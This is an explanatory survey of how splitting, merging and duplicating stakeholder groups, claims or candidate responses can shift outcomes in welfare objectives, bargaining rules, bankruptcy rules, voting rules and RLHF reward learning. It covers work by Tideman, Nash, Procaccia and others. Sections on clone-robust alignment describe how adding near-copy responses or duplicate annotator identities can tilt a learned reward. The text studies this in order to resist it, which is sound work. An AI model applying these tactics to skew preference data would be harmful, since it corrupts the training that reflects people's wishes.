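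Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in measures of whether a model is equally accurate for different groups. They divided about 5,000 simulated people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Every measure they tested, including the gap between the best and worst groups, exaggerated the true differences. The exaggeration grew with the number of groups and appeared even when the true accuracy was the same for every group. In another of their set-ups, 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the lowest observed accuracy would usually be about 65%.

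Their remedy is to estimate how much variation sampling alone would produce and subtract it. In the example with 16 groups, the variance between the observed averages would be about 0.0025, all of it due to sampling. Lum and colleagues applied a refined version of this correction to a model that predicts from census data whether people have high incomes. Before the correction, the model's success in identifying high earners appeared to differ by race and by age. Afterward, the data were compatible with no difference.

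The correction estimates how much groups vary overall, so it doesn't identify which groups are truly worse off. Leaving small groups out of the analysis is simpler, but Lum and colleagues warn that this can further marginalise already marginalised people. A minimum group size has the same drawback.

### When is a split honest disclosure?

When groups are weighted by headcount, a natural standard for judging a split is a list in which every person is a separate unit. No average can hide anyone in such a list, and any coarser list understates the inequality between people. Listing A1 separately moves the objective closer to that standard, so the split can be a correction even if A1's representatives asked for it out of self-interest. Ding and colleagues keep every persona as a separate unit, even inside a group they favour, so good results for some members can't hide poor results for others.

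Splitting only some groups can overshoot the standard. Suppose B also has two parts, one with 15% of all people and a utility of 0.5, and the other with 45% and a utility of 0.9. Splitting both groups gives A 74% of the total pull, compared with 78% when only A is split. About a quarter of A's gain therefore came from leaving B whole. A designer can avoid this by dividing every group along the same line, for instance by separating rural from urban members in both A and B.

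It also matters whether groups are defined before or after the results are known. Kearns and colleagues point out that if critics could define groups afterwards, they could accuse any imperfect classifier of unfairness to the people it misclassified. Someone could manipulate a welfare objective in the same way, by grouping the people with the lowest scores. Suppose the scores in the 400-person survey vary only because each person rated just a few responses. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 25 lowest would average about 0.01, but the same people would average about 0.5 in a new round of ratings. Trying many divisions and submitting the most favourable one also exploits chance, though to a lesser degree.

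A real difference between groups should reappear in new data. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that researchers who use finer groups report each group's size and compare coarse and fine estimates on the same questions. For groups with little data, they suggest partial pooling, which moves an uncertain estimate towards the average of related groups. They also advise checking questions on which groups broadly agree, because any differences a system produces there are spurious.

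Zhao and colleagues propose dividing respondents at random to learn whether their results depend on demographic labels or on other features of the data. The same method could test a proposed split. If random divisions into parts of the same size often produce a minimum just as low, the low minimum is not evidence that the proposed boundary marks a real difference.

A1 would pass this test easily. A survey of 400 people would include about 40 from A1, and with a standard deviation of 0.25, their average utility would have a standard error of about 0.04. A1's average of 0.2 is more than seven standard errors below A's average of 0.5, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If A1's average were 0.45, we could not tell from the same survey whether A1 was a badly served minority or the gap was due to chance.

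## What did bargaining and division theory find about splitting and merging?

Economists have studied regrouping since the 1970s in two settings. In a bargaining problem, several parties must agree on one outcome. In a claims problem, an authority divides a sum that is too small to pay everyone in full. Several of the results apply to AI objectives with little change, but others require something to divide.

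### Bargainers who enter twice

In 1950 John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains. A party's gain is its utility minus its disagreement payoff, the utility it would get if the talks failed. When the disagreement payoffs are zero, the product ranks outcomes in the same order as the geometric mean, so Nash's solution is the power-mean objective at p = 0 with equal weights. If two parties divide 1 between them and one gets u, the product u × (1 − u) is largest at u = 1/2, so each gets 1/2.

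Nash's symmetry axiom gives equal shares to parties in identical positions. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, dropped this axiom and kept the others. The solutions that satisfy the remaining axioms maximise a weighted product of the parties' gains, in which one party's gain may have a larger exponent than the other's. Kalai proved that applying Nash's symmetric rule to replicated bargainers produces exactly these solutions.

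Suppose the first party enters as two agents, and both enjoy whatever outcome the party obtains. Nash's rule now maximises u × u × (1 − u), which peaks at u = 2/3. Entering twice has moved the party from 1/2 to 2/3, as the cloning formula gives for two entries at p = 0. Exponents of 3 and 2 would correspond to three agents facing two. An observer therefore cannot tell from the outcome alone whether a party did well because someone judged it more important or because it entered more often.

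Kalai had already proposed another solution with Meir Smorodinsky in 1975. It makes each party's gain proportional to the most that party could get. When two parties divide 1, each could get at most 1, so each receives 1/2. If one party enters as two agents who each receive its full gain u, the other party gets 1 − u. All three agents still have a maximum of 1, so their gains must be equal. This means u = 1 − u, and each party still receives 1/2.

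Thomson (1986), in *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions*, showed that this immunity depends on how replication is defined. Thomson argued that Kalai's definition restricts the agents' behaviour so much that it suits only a state-controlled economy. If a party's agents can instead divide its gain between them in any way, and one party has two agents while the other has one, then three agents are dividing 1. Each could get at most 1 and each receives 1/3, so the party with two agents gets 2/3 in total.

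| Solution | One agent | Two agents who share one outcome | Two agents who divide the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

*Replication invariance on NTU games* (Calvo Ramón, García and Zarzuelo, 2001) names a distinction like this, treating "conflictual" and "non-conflictual" replication as separate concepts. Thomson's objection is persuasive for a market, where two agents of one owner can each collect money, but Kalai's restrictive definition suits a language model that behaves the same way towards everyone. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its best outcome, so it is related to max-min, which also ignores copies only when they share an outcome.

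### The joint-bargaining paradox

Merging has the opposite effect. Three equal parties who divide a total of 1 under Nash's rule get 1/3 each. If two of them bargain as a single party, they get 1/2 between them, or 1/4 each, and the outsider's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2. John Harsanyi described this in 1977, and economists call it the joint-bargaining paradox or Harsanyi's paradox because people usually expect joining forces to make them stronger.

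In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Chae and Heidhues extended Nash's solution to coalitions and found that the paradox follows. Their rule raises each person's gain to the power 1/c, where c is the size of that person's coalition, and maximises the product of the results. With a pair and one outsider, it maximises √x₁ × √x₂ × x₃, which gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Since √x₁ × √x₂ is the geometric mean of the pair's gains, the rule in effect calculates a group utility for each coalition and weights all coalitions equally.

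Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues prove in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure* that this is the only solution that meets five conditions. Three of them are Nash's: efficiency, independence from the scale and zero point of each person's utility, and independence from the removal of options that nobody chose. The fourth requires that symmetric members of a coalition be treated alike. The fifth requires that when the bargainers simply divide a fixed sum, every coalition receives the same total. Nash's original solution, applied to individuals, meets all but the fifth. The paradox therefore comes from treating coalitions as equals, whatever their size.

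Bergantiños and colleagues point out that the paradox matters less when people can't leave their coalitions. One example is a negotiation over greenhouse gas emissions between countries, seen as coalitions of local governments. In such cases the rule may still be unfair to members of large coalitions, but nobody can exploit it by regrouping.

### Keeping the right to make proposals

Chae and Heidhues explain the paradox by what they call the right to talk. Two people have two such rights if they bargain separately, but only one if they form a coalition. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, turned this explanation into a two-stage procedure. In the first stage, a randomly chosen member of each coalition proposes a division of the whole sum, and the other members accept or reject it. In the second, one coalition's proposal is selected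 at random and the other coalitions vote on it. After a rejection, the proposer or the proposing coalition may have to drop out, so delay is risky.

If every coalition is equally likely to be selected, each member of the pair makes the final proposal with probability 1/4 and the outsider with probability 1/2. These are also their shares in Harsanyi's example. Vidal-Puga instead makes a coalition's chance proportional to its size. Everyone then makes the final proposal with probability 1/3 and has an expected share of 1/3, as they would without coalitions.

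Joining can even benefit those who join when some of the money is available without unanimous agreement. In an example Vidal-Puga takes from earlier work, two people can expect about 1.135 each if they bargain separately against a third. Bargaining as one unit lowers this to 1.125 when coalitions have equal chances, but raises it to about 1.167 when their chances are proportional to size. In the published version, Vidal-Puga (2012) limits the general result, that the paradox disappears, to convex games, in which a person adds more to a coalition the larger it already is.

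Vidal-Puga shows that proportional chances can let a group gain by adding a person who contributes nothing. In his example, two people divide 1 and expect 1/2 each. A third, whose agreement nobody needs, then joins the second. Because this coalition has two members, its expected total rises to 2/3, of which 7/12 goes to the original bargainer and 1/12 to the recruit. Vidal-Puga defends the result on the grounds that a negotiator who has to consult a spouse may be harder to persuade. That defence doesn't apply to an AI objective that weights groups by headcount, because the recruit only adds to the count and nobody has to persuade them.

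### How much power should size confer?

Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derive a family of solutions that includes both conventions. They show that a group of c people has bargaining power proportional to c^α under a consistency axiom and some invariance and monotonicity conditions, where α is a constant of at least 0 that the axioms do not determine. Every group has the same power when α = 0, which corresponds to equal group weights, and power is proportional to headcount when α = 1.

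The next table returns to the three people who divide 1, two of whom merge. The pair's share is 2^α/(2^α + 1).

| α | The pair's share | Each member's share | Effect of merging on each member (from 0.333) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | Loss |
| 0.5 | 0.586 | 0.293 | Smaller loss |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | None |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.400 | Gain |

Dividing a group into two halves multiplies its combined power by 2^(1 − α), so groups gain power by splitting when α is below 1 and by merging when it is above 1.

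A designer might choose α = 0.5 as a compromise between protecting small groups and counting people equally. The groups of 10 and 90 people from the first section would then have powers of √10 and √90, or 25% and 75% of the total. If the larger group registers as nine groups of 10, its combined share rises to 90%, the same as under headcount weights, and the small group loses its extra protection.

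### When a coalition need not act as one

Harsanyi's paradox assumes that a coalition must act as a single bargainer. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* describes an earlier result for coalitions whose members could sign a binding contract to share their proceeds and still negotiate individually. These coalitions had no effect on the outcome if everyone valued money in proportion to its amount.

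Imai then gives an example where such contracts do help. One person's utility is proportional to the money they receive, while the other two have diminishing returns, with utility equal to the square root of their money. Nash's rule gives the first person 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. If the other two had to bargain as one, their joint share would fall from 1/2 to 1/3. But they can write a contract under which one of them gains steeply from every extra unit the coalition wins. That member becomes a tougher negotiator, and the joint share rises to 2/3 when delay reduces payoffs only slightly. The member who proposes the contract benefits, though the partner may not.

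*Group bargaining*, by Sethi and Yoo, models two groups that bargain over a fixed sum and must each ratify the agreement by a vote of their members. In the model, a group's total share does not depend on its size, but it rises with the majority required for ratification, because a higher threshold makes the group harder to satisfy.

These advantages come from the ability to refuse, which stakeholder groups in AI training seldom have. The objective assigns a group some influence and computes its utility, and the group cannot delay training by voting against the result. Harsanyi's assumption that a merged group acts as a single unit is therefore almost literally true of a welfare objective, because two entries become one and no contract between the members can restore the second.

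### Dividing an estate that is too small

When a firm goes bankrupt, its creditors have claims that add up to more than its assets. *Claims Problems* (2014), a survey of the field, dates the formal study of such cases to 1982, although records of disputes and how they were resolved go back to antiquity. Three rules dominate the literature, and *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) describes them as follows.

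- The proportional rule pays the same fraction of every claim. It is the rule most used in practice.
- Constrained equal awards pays everyone the same amount, except that nobody receives more than they claimed.
- Constrained equal losses deducts the same amount from every claim, except that nobody's payment falls below zero.

Suppose two creditors each claim 2 from an estate of 2. The constrained equal awards, constrained equal losses and proportional rules all pay them 1 each. If one creditor transfers half of its claim to a subsidiary, the claims become 2, 1 and 1. Constrained equal awards then pays each claimant 2/3, so the creditor who split collects 4/3 in total. Constrained equal losses deducts 2/3 from each claim, leaving 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and the creditor who split collects 2/3. The proportional rule pays half of every claim, so that creditor still gets 1.

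| Rule | One claim of 2 | Two claims of 1, combined | Move that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained equal awards | 1 | 4/3 | Splitting |
| Constrained equal losses | 1 | 2/3 | Merging |
| Proportional | 1 | 1 | Neither |

The second row also shows that creditors can gain by merging. Under constrained equal losses, two creditors with claims of 1 each would get 2/3 in total if they stayed separate and 1 if they combined their claims, because the rule makes one deduction from a merged claim instead of two.

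### Why only the proportional rule resists both moves

O'Neill (1982), in *A problem of rights arbitration from the Talmud*, proved that the proportional rule is the only one that satisfies five conditions:

- Efficiency: the rule pays out the whole estate.
- Symmetry: equal claims receive equal payments.
- Continuity at one point or more: for at least one problem, tiny changes in the figures cause only tiny changes in the payments.
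- Independence of dummies: adding a claimant who claims nothing affects nobody else.
- Non-manipulability: combining several claims, or dividing one claim among several claimants, never changes their total payment.

Later work showed that most of these conditions are unnecessary. Youngsub Chun found that the condition about dummies follows from the others, as de Frutos (1999) reports in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*. De Frutos then proved that symmetry and continuity are also redundant, so any rule that pays out the whole estate and resists both splitting and merging must be proportional.

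A numerical example shows the central step of the proof. Suppose two creditors claim 3 and 1 from an estate of 2. If the first splits the claim into three claims of 1, there are four equal claimants, and each must get 1/2. Splitting may not change the first creditor's total, so the undivided claim of 3 must also receive 3/2. The same argument works for any claims that are whole multiples of a common unit, and other claims can be bounded above and below by claims that are.

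Calleja et al. (2022), in *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems*, show that a narrower requirement also singles out the proportional rule when all claims are positive rational numbers. They require only that identical claimants cannot gain by merging and that nobody can gain by splitting into identical claimants.

De Frutos also treated splitting and merging separately, since some claimants can do only one. A bank can split its claim by passing part of it to a subsidiary. Married taxpayers may be able to file jointly, but one taxpayer cannot file as two. She considered rules that are continuous, symmetric and consistent. Consistency means that if some claimants take their payments and leave, applying the rule again to the remaining claimants and money gives the same payments. Under such a rule, a claimant's payment depends on the claim and on one number that is the same for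 everyone, such as the cap in constrained equal awards.

Claimants never gain by merging if, with that number held fixed, payment rises more and more slowly as the claim grows. They never gain by splitting if it rises faster and faster. De Frutos describes rules that resist merging as broadly egalitarian in gains, and rules that resist splitting as egalitarian in losses.

Power-mean objectives favor equal gains. When claimants to an estate have equal weights and each one's utility is the payment received, any exponent p below 1 gives a higher score when money moves from a claimant with more to one with less. The score is highest when everyone has the same amount or has been paid in full, which is the constrained equal awards division. Since this division is the same for every p below 1, lowering p does not discourage splitting when an estate is being divided.

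Rules closer to proportionality reduce the gain from manipulation but don't remove it. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (Schlegel, 2026) describes a continuous family of rules with a parameter θ. The family runs from constrained equal awards at minus infinity, through the proportional rule at 0, to constrained equal losses at plus infinity. Lower values divide the estate more evenly. Merging never benefits creditors when θ is 0 or less, and splitting never benefits them when θ is 0 or more, so only the proportional rule prevents gains from both. In the example with two claims of 2, a creditor who splits one of them collects about 1.12 at θ = −1, compared with 1 under the proportional rule and 4/3 under constrained equal awards.

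Under some rules, creditors can gain by either splitting or merging, but they need to know the size of the estate to choose between them. The Talmud rule equalises awards when the estate is less than half of the total claims, with no creditor getting more than half of their claim. When the estate is larger, it equalises losses, with no creditor losing more than half. De Frutos gives an example with claims of 100, 200, 300 and 400. With an estate of 400, the largest creditor gets 125, but would get 175 by splitting the claim into two equal parts. With an estate of 700, the two smallest creditors get about 167 between them, but would get 200 by merging.

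### Where proportional division stops working

Proportional division needs a quantity that adds up when claimants merge, as money owed does. What people can achieve together often doesn't add up this way. In *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, Knudsen and Østerdal (2005) study problems in which each set of people could earn some amount without the others. They prove that no solution that ignores people's names can resist both merging and splitting in all such problems, or even in all the well-behaved ones.

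Their proof uses three people who earn 6 together. The first two would earn 1 each alone and 4 as a pair. The third would earn 2 alone and 3 with either of the others. If the first two merge, the problem looks like one with three equal people who could earn 2 each, so the merged pair must get 4 and the third person 2. By symmetry, each member of the pair gets 2. But if the second and third people merge, they could earn 3 without the first, who could earn 1. This looks like a problem with four equal people, three of whom have merged, so the merged pair must get three quarters of 6, or 4.5. Separately they got 2 each, or 4 in total, so no division of the 6 satisfies both mergers.

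Proportional division also relies on honest claims, and Zumer and colleagues note that it rewards anyone who can exaggerate. They analyse a system in which creditors pay to support each unit they claim, and pay more for false units than for true ones. In this system, the proportional rule guarantees honest claims only if true claims cost nothing to support and each false unit costs at least as much as it is worth. They also report that if claims are free to make and everyone can claim up to the same limit, then under broad conditions every claimant receives the smaller of that limit and an equal share of the estate, regardless of what they were really owed.

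### From estates to shared models

The claims result applies directly to the weights in an AI objective, with the total weight of 1 as the estate and each group's headcount as its claim. Suppose a designer wants weights that depend only on headcounts, are equal for groups of equal size, and don't let any group change its total weight by splitting or merging. If every person is listed separately, each of n people must have a weight of 1/n. Merging s of them can't change their total, so a group of s people must have a weight of s/n. Headcount weights are therefore the only ones that meet these conditions. Equal group weights correspond to equal awards, which is why a group can gain weight under them by splitting.

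But this result covers only the weights, and splitting can still shift influence through the utilities, as the example of groups A1 and A2 showed. The solution of Chae and Heidhues could be adapted to fix this when p = 0. It takes the geometric mean of gains inside each group as well as across groups. If groups are also weighted by headcount, the gain of a person in a group of c, out of n people in total, gets an exponent of 1/c from the mean inside the group and c/n from the mean across groups. These multiply to 1/n for everybody, so regrouping the same people cannot affect the choice of model. Most AI objectives lack this property because they average rewards inside a group and apply the inequality-averse formula only between groups.

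Results about payments transfer less well to a shared model, because the model is a public good and copies of a group do not have to divide its benefits. Splitting a claim raised the creditor's total from 1 to 4/3 under constrained equal awards, a bankruptcy rule, but splitting a group into identical parts gains nothing under max-min, the rule's nearest counterpart for a shared model. The bankruptcy result is relevant only for divisible resources, such as human labels.

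Harsanyi's paradox also occurs when the groups share a model. Suppose that p = 0, two units want the same behaviour, a third wants the opposite, and their utilities trade off one for one. If all three have equal weights, the two allies each have a utility of 2/3. If the designer merges them and again gives every unit equal weight, both fall to 1/2. In Harsanyi's example, each member fell from 1/3 to 1/4. The proportional loss is the same, a quarter, but his figures are lower because the members had to divide their joint share.

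The disagreement payoff in bargaining theory has no obvious counterpart in AI training. Nash measured each party's gain from what it would get without an agreement, which gave utility a zero point. Rewards learned from comparisons have no natural zero, and "no agreement" could mean the model before training, a refusal to answer, or no model at all. A group that can influence which of these is used has another way to gain. If two parties divide 1 and one of them has a disagreement payoff of 0.2 instead of 0, Nash's rule gives it 0.6 instead of 0.5, even though the parties and their weights are unchanged.

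## Does independence of clones protect against cloned stakeholders?

Independence of clones, a condition from voting theory, requires that adding near-identical options to a ballot not change which kind of option wins. It applies to cloned options, such as election candidates or a chatbot's responses, but not to cloned voters, such as a stakeholder who registers twice. AI training is open to both kinds of cloning, and a method that prevents one may offer no protection against the other.

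### Tideman's axiom

*Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) begins with a story from Tideman's school days. When he was 12, he ran for class treasurer against Michelle, so he nominated her best friend Charlotte too. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's voters all preferred Michelle to him, he would have lost to Michelle alone by 23 to 13.

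Tideman calls a set of two or more candidates clones if at least one candidate is outside the set and no voter ranks an outsider between members of the set or tied with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing a clone from the ballot never changes whether the winner comes from the set or whether any particular outsider wins.

Under the Borda count, an extra candidate can help the side it resembles, whereas in the school election it split that side's vote and hurt it. Voters give each candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it. Suppose 60% of voters prefer X to Y and 40% prefer Y to X, so X wins by an average of 0.6 points to 0.4. Y's supporters then add Y′, a near-copy that everyone ranks just below Y.

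| Voters | Ranking | Points for X | Points for Y | Points for Y′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | X, Y, Y′ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | Y, Y′, X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | **1.2** | **1.4** | **0.4** |

Y now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. If Y's supporters add m such copies, they win whenever their share of the voters is above 1/(m + 2). One copy is enough if they are more than a third of the voters, and nine copies are enough if they are 10%.

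Some rules satisfy the axiom. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, and when a clone is eliminated, its votes pass to the other clones. Tideman's own rule, ranked pairs, accepts the results of head-to-head contests from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any result that would contradict those already accepted. It was independent of clones except in a few cases involving ties. Zavist and Tideman (1989) removed these exceptions with a special tie-breaking rule in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*. X still wins the example above under either method because 60% of voters rank it first.

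### Why copied responses matter in reward learning

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues brought the axiom to AI researchers' attention in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). They observed that a chatbot's responses to a prompt may often be very similar, and that some standard forms of RLHF implicitly use the Borda count.

The link to Borda comes from how developers fit a reward model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof for the ideal case, in which the data show how people would choose between every pair of responses and each response can have any reward. The fitted rewards predict how often a response would beat a randomly drawn rival. At the best fit, this prediction must equal the response's actual average win rate, because otherwise raising or lowering its reward would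 improve the fit. Responses with higher rewards have higher predicted win rates, so the rewards rank responses by average win rate, as the Borda count does.

The average therefore depends on which rivals are in the data. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model tends to concentrate on a few kinds of answer, so sampling from it produces many paraphrases of each. The number of paraphrases depends on sampling and filtering, and may have little to do with what people want. Later training can also magnify a small error in the rewards, because strong optimisation turns small differences in reward into large differences in how often the model gives each response.

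### Robustness to near-copies

Developers can merge the data for exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to handle. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, represent each response as a point in space. For text, the coordinates could be an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar texts lie close together. They call a method robust to approximate clones if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ, there is some distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has only small effects:

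- the new response and its neighbour receive rewards that differ by at most δ;
- the reward of every response already in the set changes by at most δ.

This is a stronger requirement than Tideman's, which protects only the choice of winner.

The standard method, regularised maximum likelihood, fails the test. It finds the rewards that make people's observed choices most probable, with a penalty for large rewards. Procaccia and colleagues prove the failure with three responses and three types of annotator. Their experiment on descriptions of Paris has the same pattern of preferences, so the responses can be called romance, art and food. Of the annotators, 40% prefer romance, then art, then food; 30% prefer food, then romance, then art; and 30% prefer art, then food, then romance. Their choices are slightly random, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The table gives the probability that each response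 beats each of the others, counting a comparison with itself or its copy as 0.5.

| Response | Against romance | Against art | Against food | Total | Total with food listed twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | **1.59** | 2.04 |
| Art | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | **2.14** |
| Food | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Copying the food response makes art the winner. Art beats food 64% of the time and romance beats food only 45% of the time, so a second food response adds more to art's total than to romance's. Someone who wants art to win could therefore add food responses, which is not an obvious way to cheat.

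The copy doesn't help food itself because annotators are indifferent between the two versions. In the earlier example, Y gained because everyone ranked Y′ below it. If voters had been indifferent between Y and Y′, both options would have received half a point per voter from that comparison, and X would have stayed ahead, 1.2 to 0.9.

These effects also occur only when annotators disagree. If all annotators share one reward function and choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, then with enough data, maximum likelihood without the penalty recovers that function, however many copies there are. Learning a separate reward function for each like-minded group, as several methods in the first section do, should therefore reduce the problem.

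### The weighted version

Procaccia and colleagues' remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. The fit then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses, and also weights the penalty on large rewards.

They illustrate the weights with a square with sides of length 1. Responses at three of the corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response, at (0.9, 1), cuts the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Together they have 0.42, only a little more than the original had alone, and the other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

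In the Paris example, suppose each topic starts with a weight of one third and the two food responses share food's third. Romance's weighted win rate stays at 0.53 and art's at 0.50, so romance still wins. When responses are spread evenly over the space, all the weights are equal and the method gives the same rewards as the standard one.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones. Their bound on the change in rewards is proportional to the square root of the distance between the copy and the original, so making the bound ten times smaller requires a copy a hundred times closer. The bound also depends on the responses already in the data, so no single distance is safe for every dataset.

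The proof assumes that each annotator's reward changes gradually across the space, so that nearby responses always have similar rewards. An embedding may violate this if, for instance, inserting "not" reverses an answer's meaning but barely changes the answer's position. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen embedding and distance measure, so designers still have to decide which responses count as close. The proof also assumes that the data are representative, meaning that for every pair of responses, the observed choices match those of a fixed population of annotators.

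A further assumption is that each response can have its own reward. Real reward models score all responses with one set of parameters, and near-copies can then cause a different problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters. In one example, two voters agree that one of two near-copies is better, but the fitted model gives the other a higher reward. The copies differ so little that comparing them barely affects the fit, which mostly reflects larger disagreements about other responses. The paper shows that the problem can persist with more flexible reward functions, including polynomials of any fixed degree. Robustness to approximate clones would not rule it out, because the two rewards can be almost equal and still be in the wrong order.

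Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the language model GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated the three types of annotator. They used two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. One covered romance, art and food, and the other added restaurants, a near-copy of food. With the standard method, adding restaurants changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art, as in the table. With the weighted method, the average rewards stayed roughly the same. The researchers designed this case to show the problem and draw no conclusion about how common such clones are in real training data.

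### Do clone-proof voting rules handle near-clones?

A developer could instead replace the Borda count with a voting rule that satisfies Tideman's axiom. But the axiom applies only when every voter ranks the clones next to each other. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) examines what happens when a few voters do not. He measures how close two candidates are by how people rank them instead of by their content. One measure is the share of voters who place another candidate between the two, and the other is the average number of candidates they place there.

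Any voting rule that follows the majority when there are two candidates can be affected by near-clones, which are candidates that almost all voters rank next to each other. Suppose 50 voters rank A, B, C in that order, 50 rank C, B, A, and one ranks A, C, B. A and B are near-clones because all but one of the 101 voters rank them next to each other. A is the first choice of 51 voters and wins under instant runoff or ranked pairs. If A withdraws, a rule unaffected by near-clones would elect B, but a majority rule elects C, who beats B by 51 to 50. Delemazure proves that no rule that follows the majority between two candidates can avoid this kind of failure, however small the share of voters who separate the near-clones.

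That may be too much to ask, since the last voter puts A first and B last. Delemazure considers a weaker condition: for at least one of the two near-clones, removing it must not change whether a near-clone wins or, if neither does, which outsider wins. With four or more candidates, instant runoff, ranked pairs and the Schulze method (another rule based on head-to-head contests) all fail it. In his examples, one of the near-clones wins when both stand, but an outsider wins if either withdraws. With three candidates and no tie for first place, ranked pairs and Schulze always meet the weaker condition, and instant runoff meets it if at most a third of voters separate the near-clones.

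Failures were less common in real votes. Delemazure studied 1,070 local elections in Scotland, 48 figure skating competitions and 2,581 small deliberations in which five people ranked four statements written by a language model. No Scottish election had exact clones, but 36.5% of the deliberations did, about twice the rate expected from random rankings. The next table shows how often a rule passed the original, stricter test. Here, two candidates are near-clones if at least one voter, but no more than 20% of voters, separated them.

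| Rule | Exact clones, deliberations | Near-clones, deliberations | Near-clones, Scottish elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 100% | 85% | 94% |
| Ranked pairs | 100% | 83% | 94% |
| Borda count | 91% | 71% | 84% |
| Plurality (most first choices) | 91% | 73% | 84% |

In the skating data, all four rules passed for every pair of exact clones or near-clones, probably because most competitions had a clear winner. In the other two datasets, the rules that satisfy Tideman's axiom failed on near-clones at most about half as often as the other rules. Of the three datasets, the deliberations most resemble AI training, because a language model wrote the options from the same participants' opinions. The rules that satisfy the axiom still failed there for about one near-clone pair in six.

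Choosing responses at random doesn't solve the problem either. Halpern and colleagues discuss maximal lotteries, which assign probabilities to responses so that no other lottery would be preferred on average. Some newer training methods aim for a maximal lottery instead of fitting a reward. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect the lottery, but adding near-copies can, however close they are to the original.

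### When people vote twice

Suppose 10 people choose between X and Y, with 6 for X and 4 for Y. If each of Y's supporters casts two votes, Y wins by 8 to 6. Instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze all follow the majority when there are two options, so they all elect Y. Independence of clones offers no protection, because neither option is a clone.

The next table compares this with adding a near-copy of Y that everyone ranks just below it.

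| Rule | Winner originally | Winner after copying Y | Winner after Y's supporters vote twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | X | Y | Y |
| Instant runoff | X | X | Y |
| Ranked pairs | X | X | Y |

A better voting rule can't easily fix the result in the last column. Tideman notes that with two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all ballots alike, treats both options alike, never penalises an option for gaining support and leaves every tie within one vote of being broken. A rule with these properties must elect Y if there are 8 ballots for Y and 6 for X. Copying does no harm if everyone does it equally, since X wins 12 to 8 just as it wins 6 to 4. But Y wins if each of its 4 supporters casts more than one and a half times as many votes as each of X's 6 supporters.

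The weighted reward-learning method has the same weakness. Double voting adds no new responses, so the weights of X and Y don't change, but Y's share of the choices rises from 40% to 57%. Without the penalty on large rewards, the fitted difference in reward changes from 0.41 in X's favour to 0.29 in Y's. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the data represent a fixed population of annotators, and inventing annotators changes the population that the data appear to represent.

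Power-mean objectives show the gap even more clearly. They are independent of cloned options at every exponent, because each candidate model's score depends only on the utilities that stakeholder groups assign to it. Adding a near-copy of one model to the shortlist therefore leaves the other scores unchanged. Yet in the earlier example with two candidate models and p = 0, listing one group twice changed which model won.

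In a public consultation where participants can propose statements, independence of clones protects against a group that submits many versions of the same idea, or of an idea that its favourite would easily beat. Resistance to people who take part under several identities is a different property, called false-name-proofness, and Conitzer and colleagues discuss the two separately.

### Why agreement between people is different

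Both properties are meant to stop anyone from gaining influence through mere repetition. But applying Tideman's condition directly to voters would make a voting rule ignore how many people hold each opinion. The condition would require that removing one of two identical ballots never changes the result. Identical ballots could then be removed one at a time until only one was left for each ranking, so votes of 6 to 4 and 999 to 1 would both become 1 to 1.

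Options can be merged without this loss. If two responses say the same thing, comparing X with either one measures the same preference. Adding the second response therefore reveals nothing new about what people want, though new judgements about it do add to the data on that preference. A second person who agrees with the first does provide new evidence about the population. If an eleventh person joins the group of 10 and supports Y, the best estimate of Y's support rises from 40% to 45%. If one of the original 10 opens a second account to support Y again, the estimate should stay at 40%. In both cases, the system receives one more ballot for Y, and the ballot alone does not show whether it came from a new person.

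Conitzer and colleagues note that some evaluators may be influenced by others, so their answers should perhaps not count as fully separate. That could justify giving those answers less weight when annotators are only a sample used to estimate what a larger population wants. It is a weaker reason to give less weight to stakeholders whose own welfare the objective is meant to include, because someone who adopted all their opinions from a friend is still a second person whom the model can serve well or badly.

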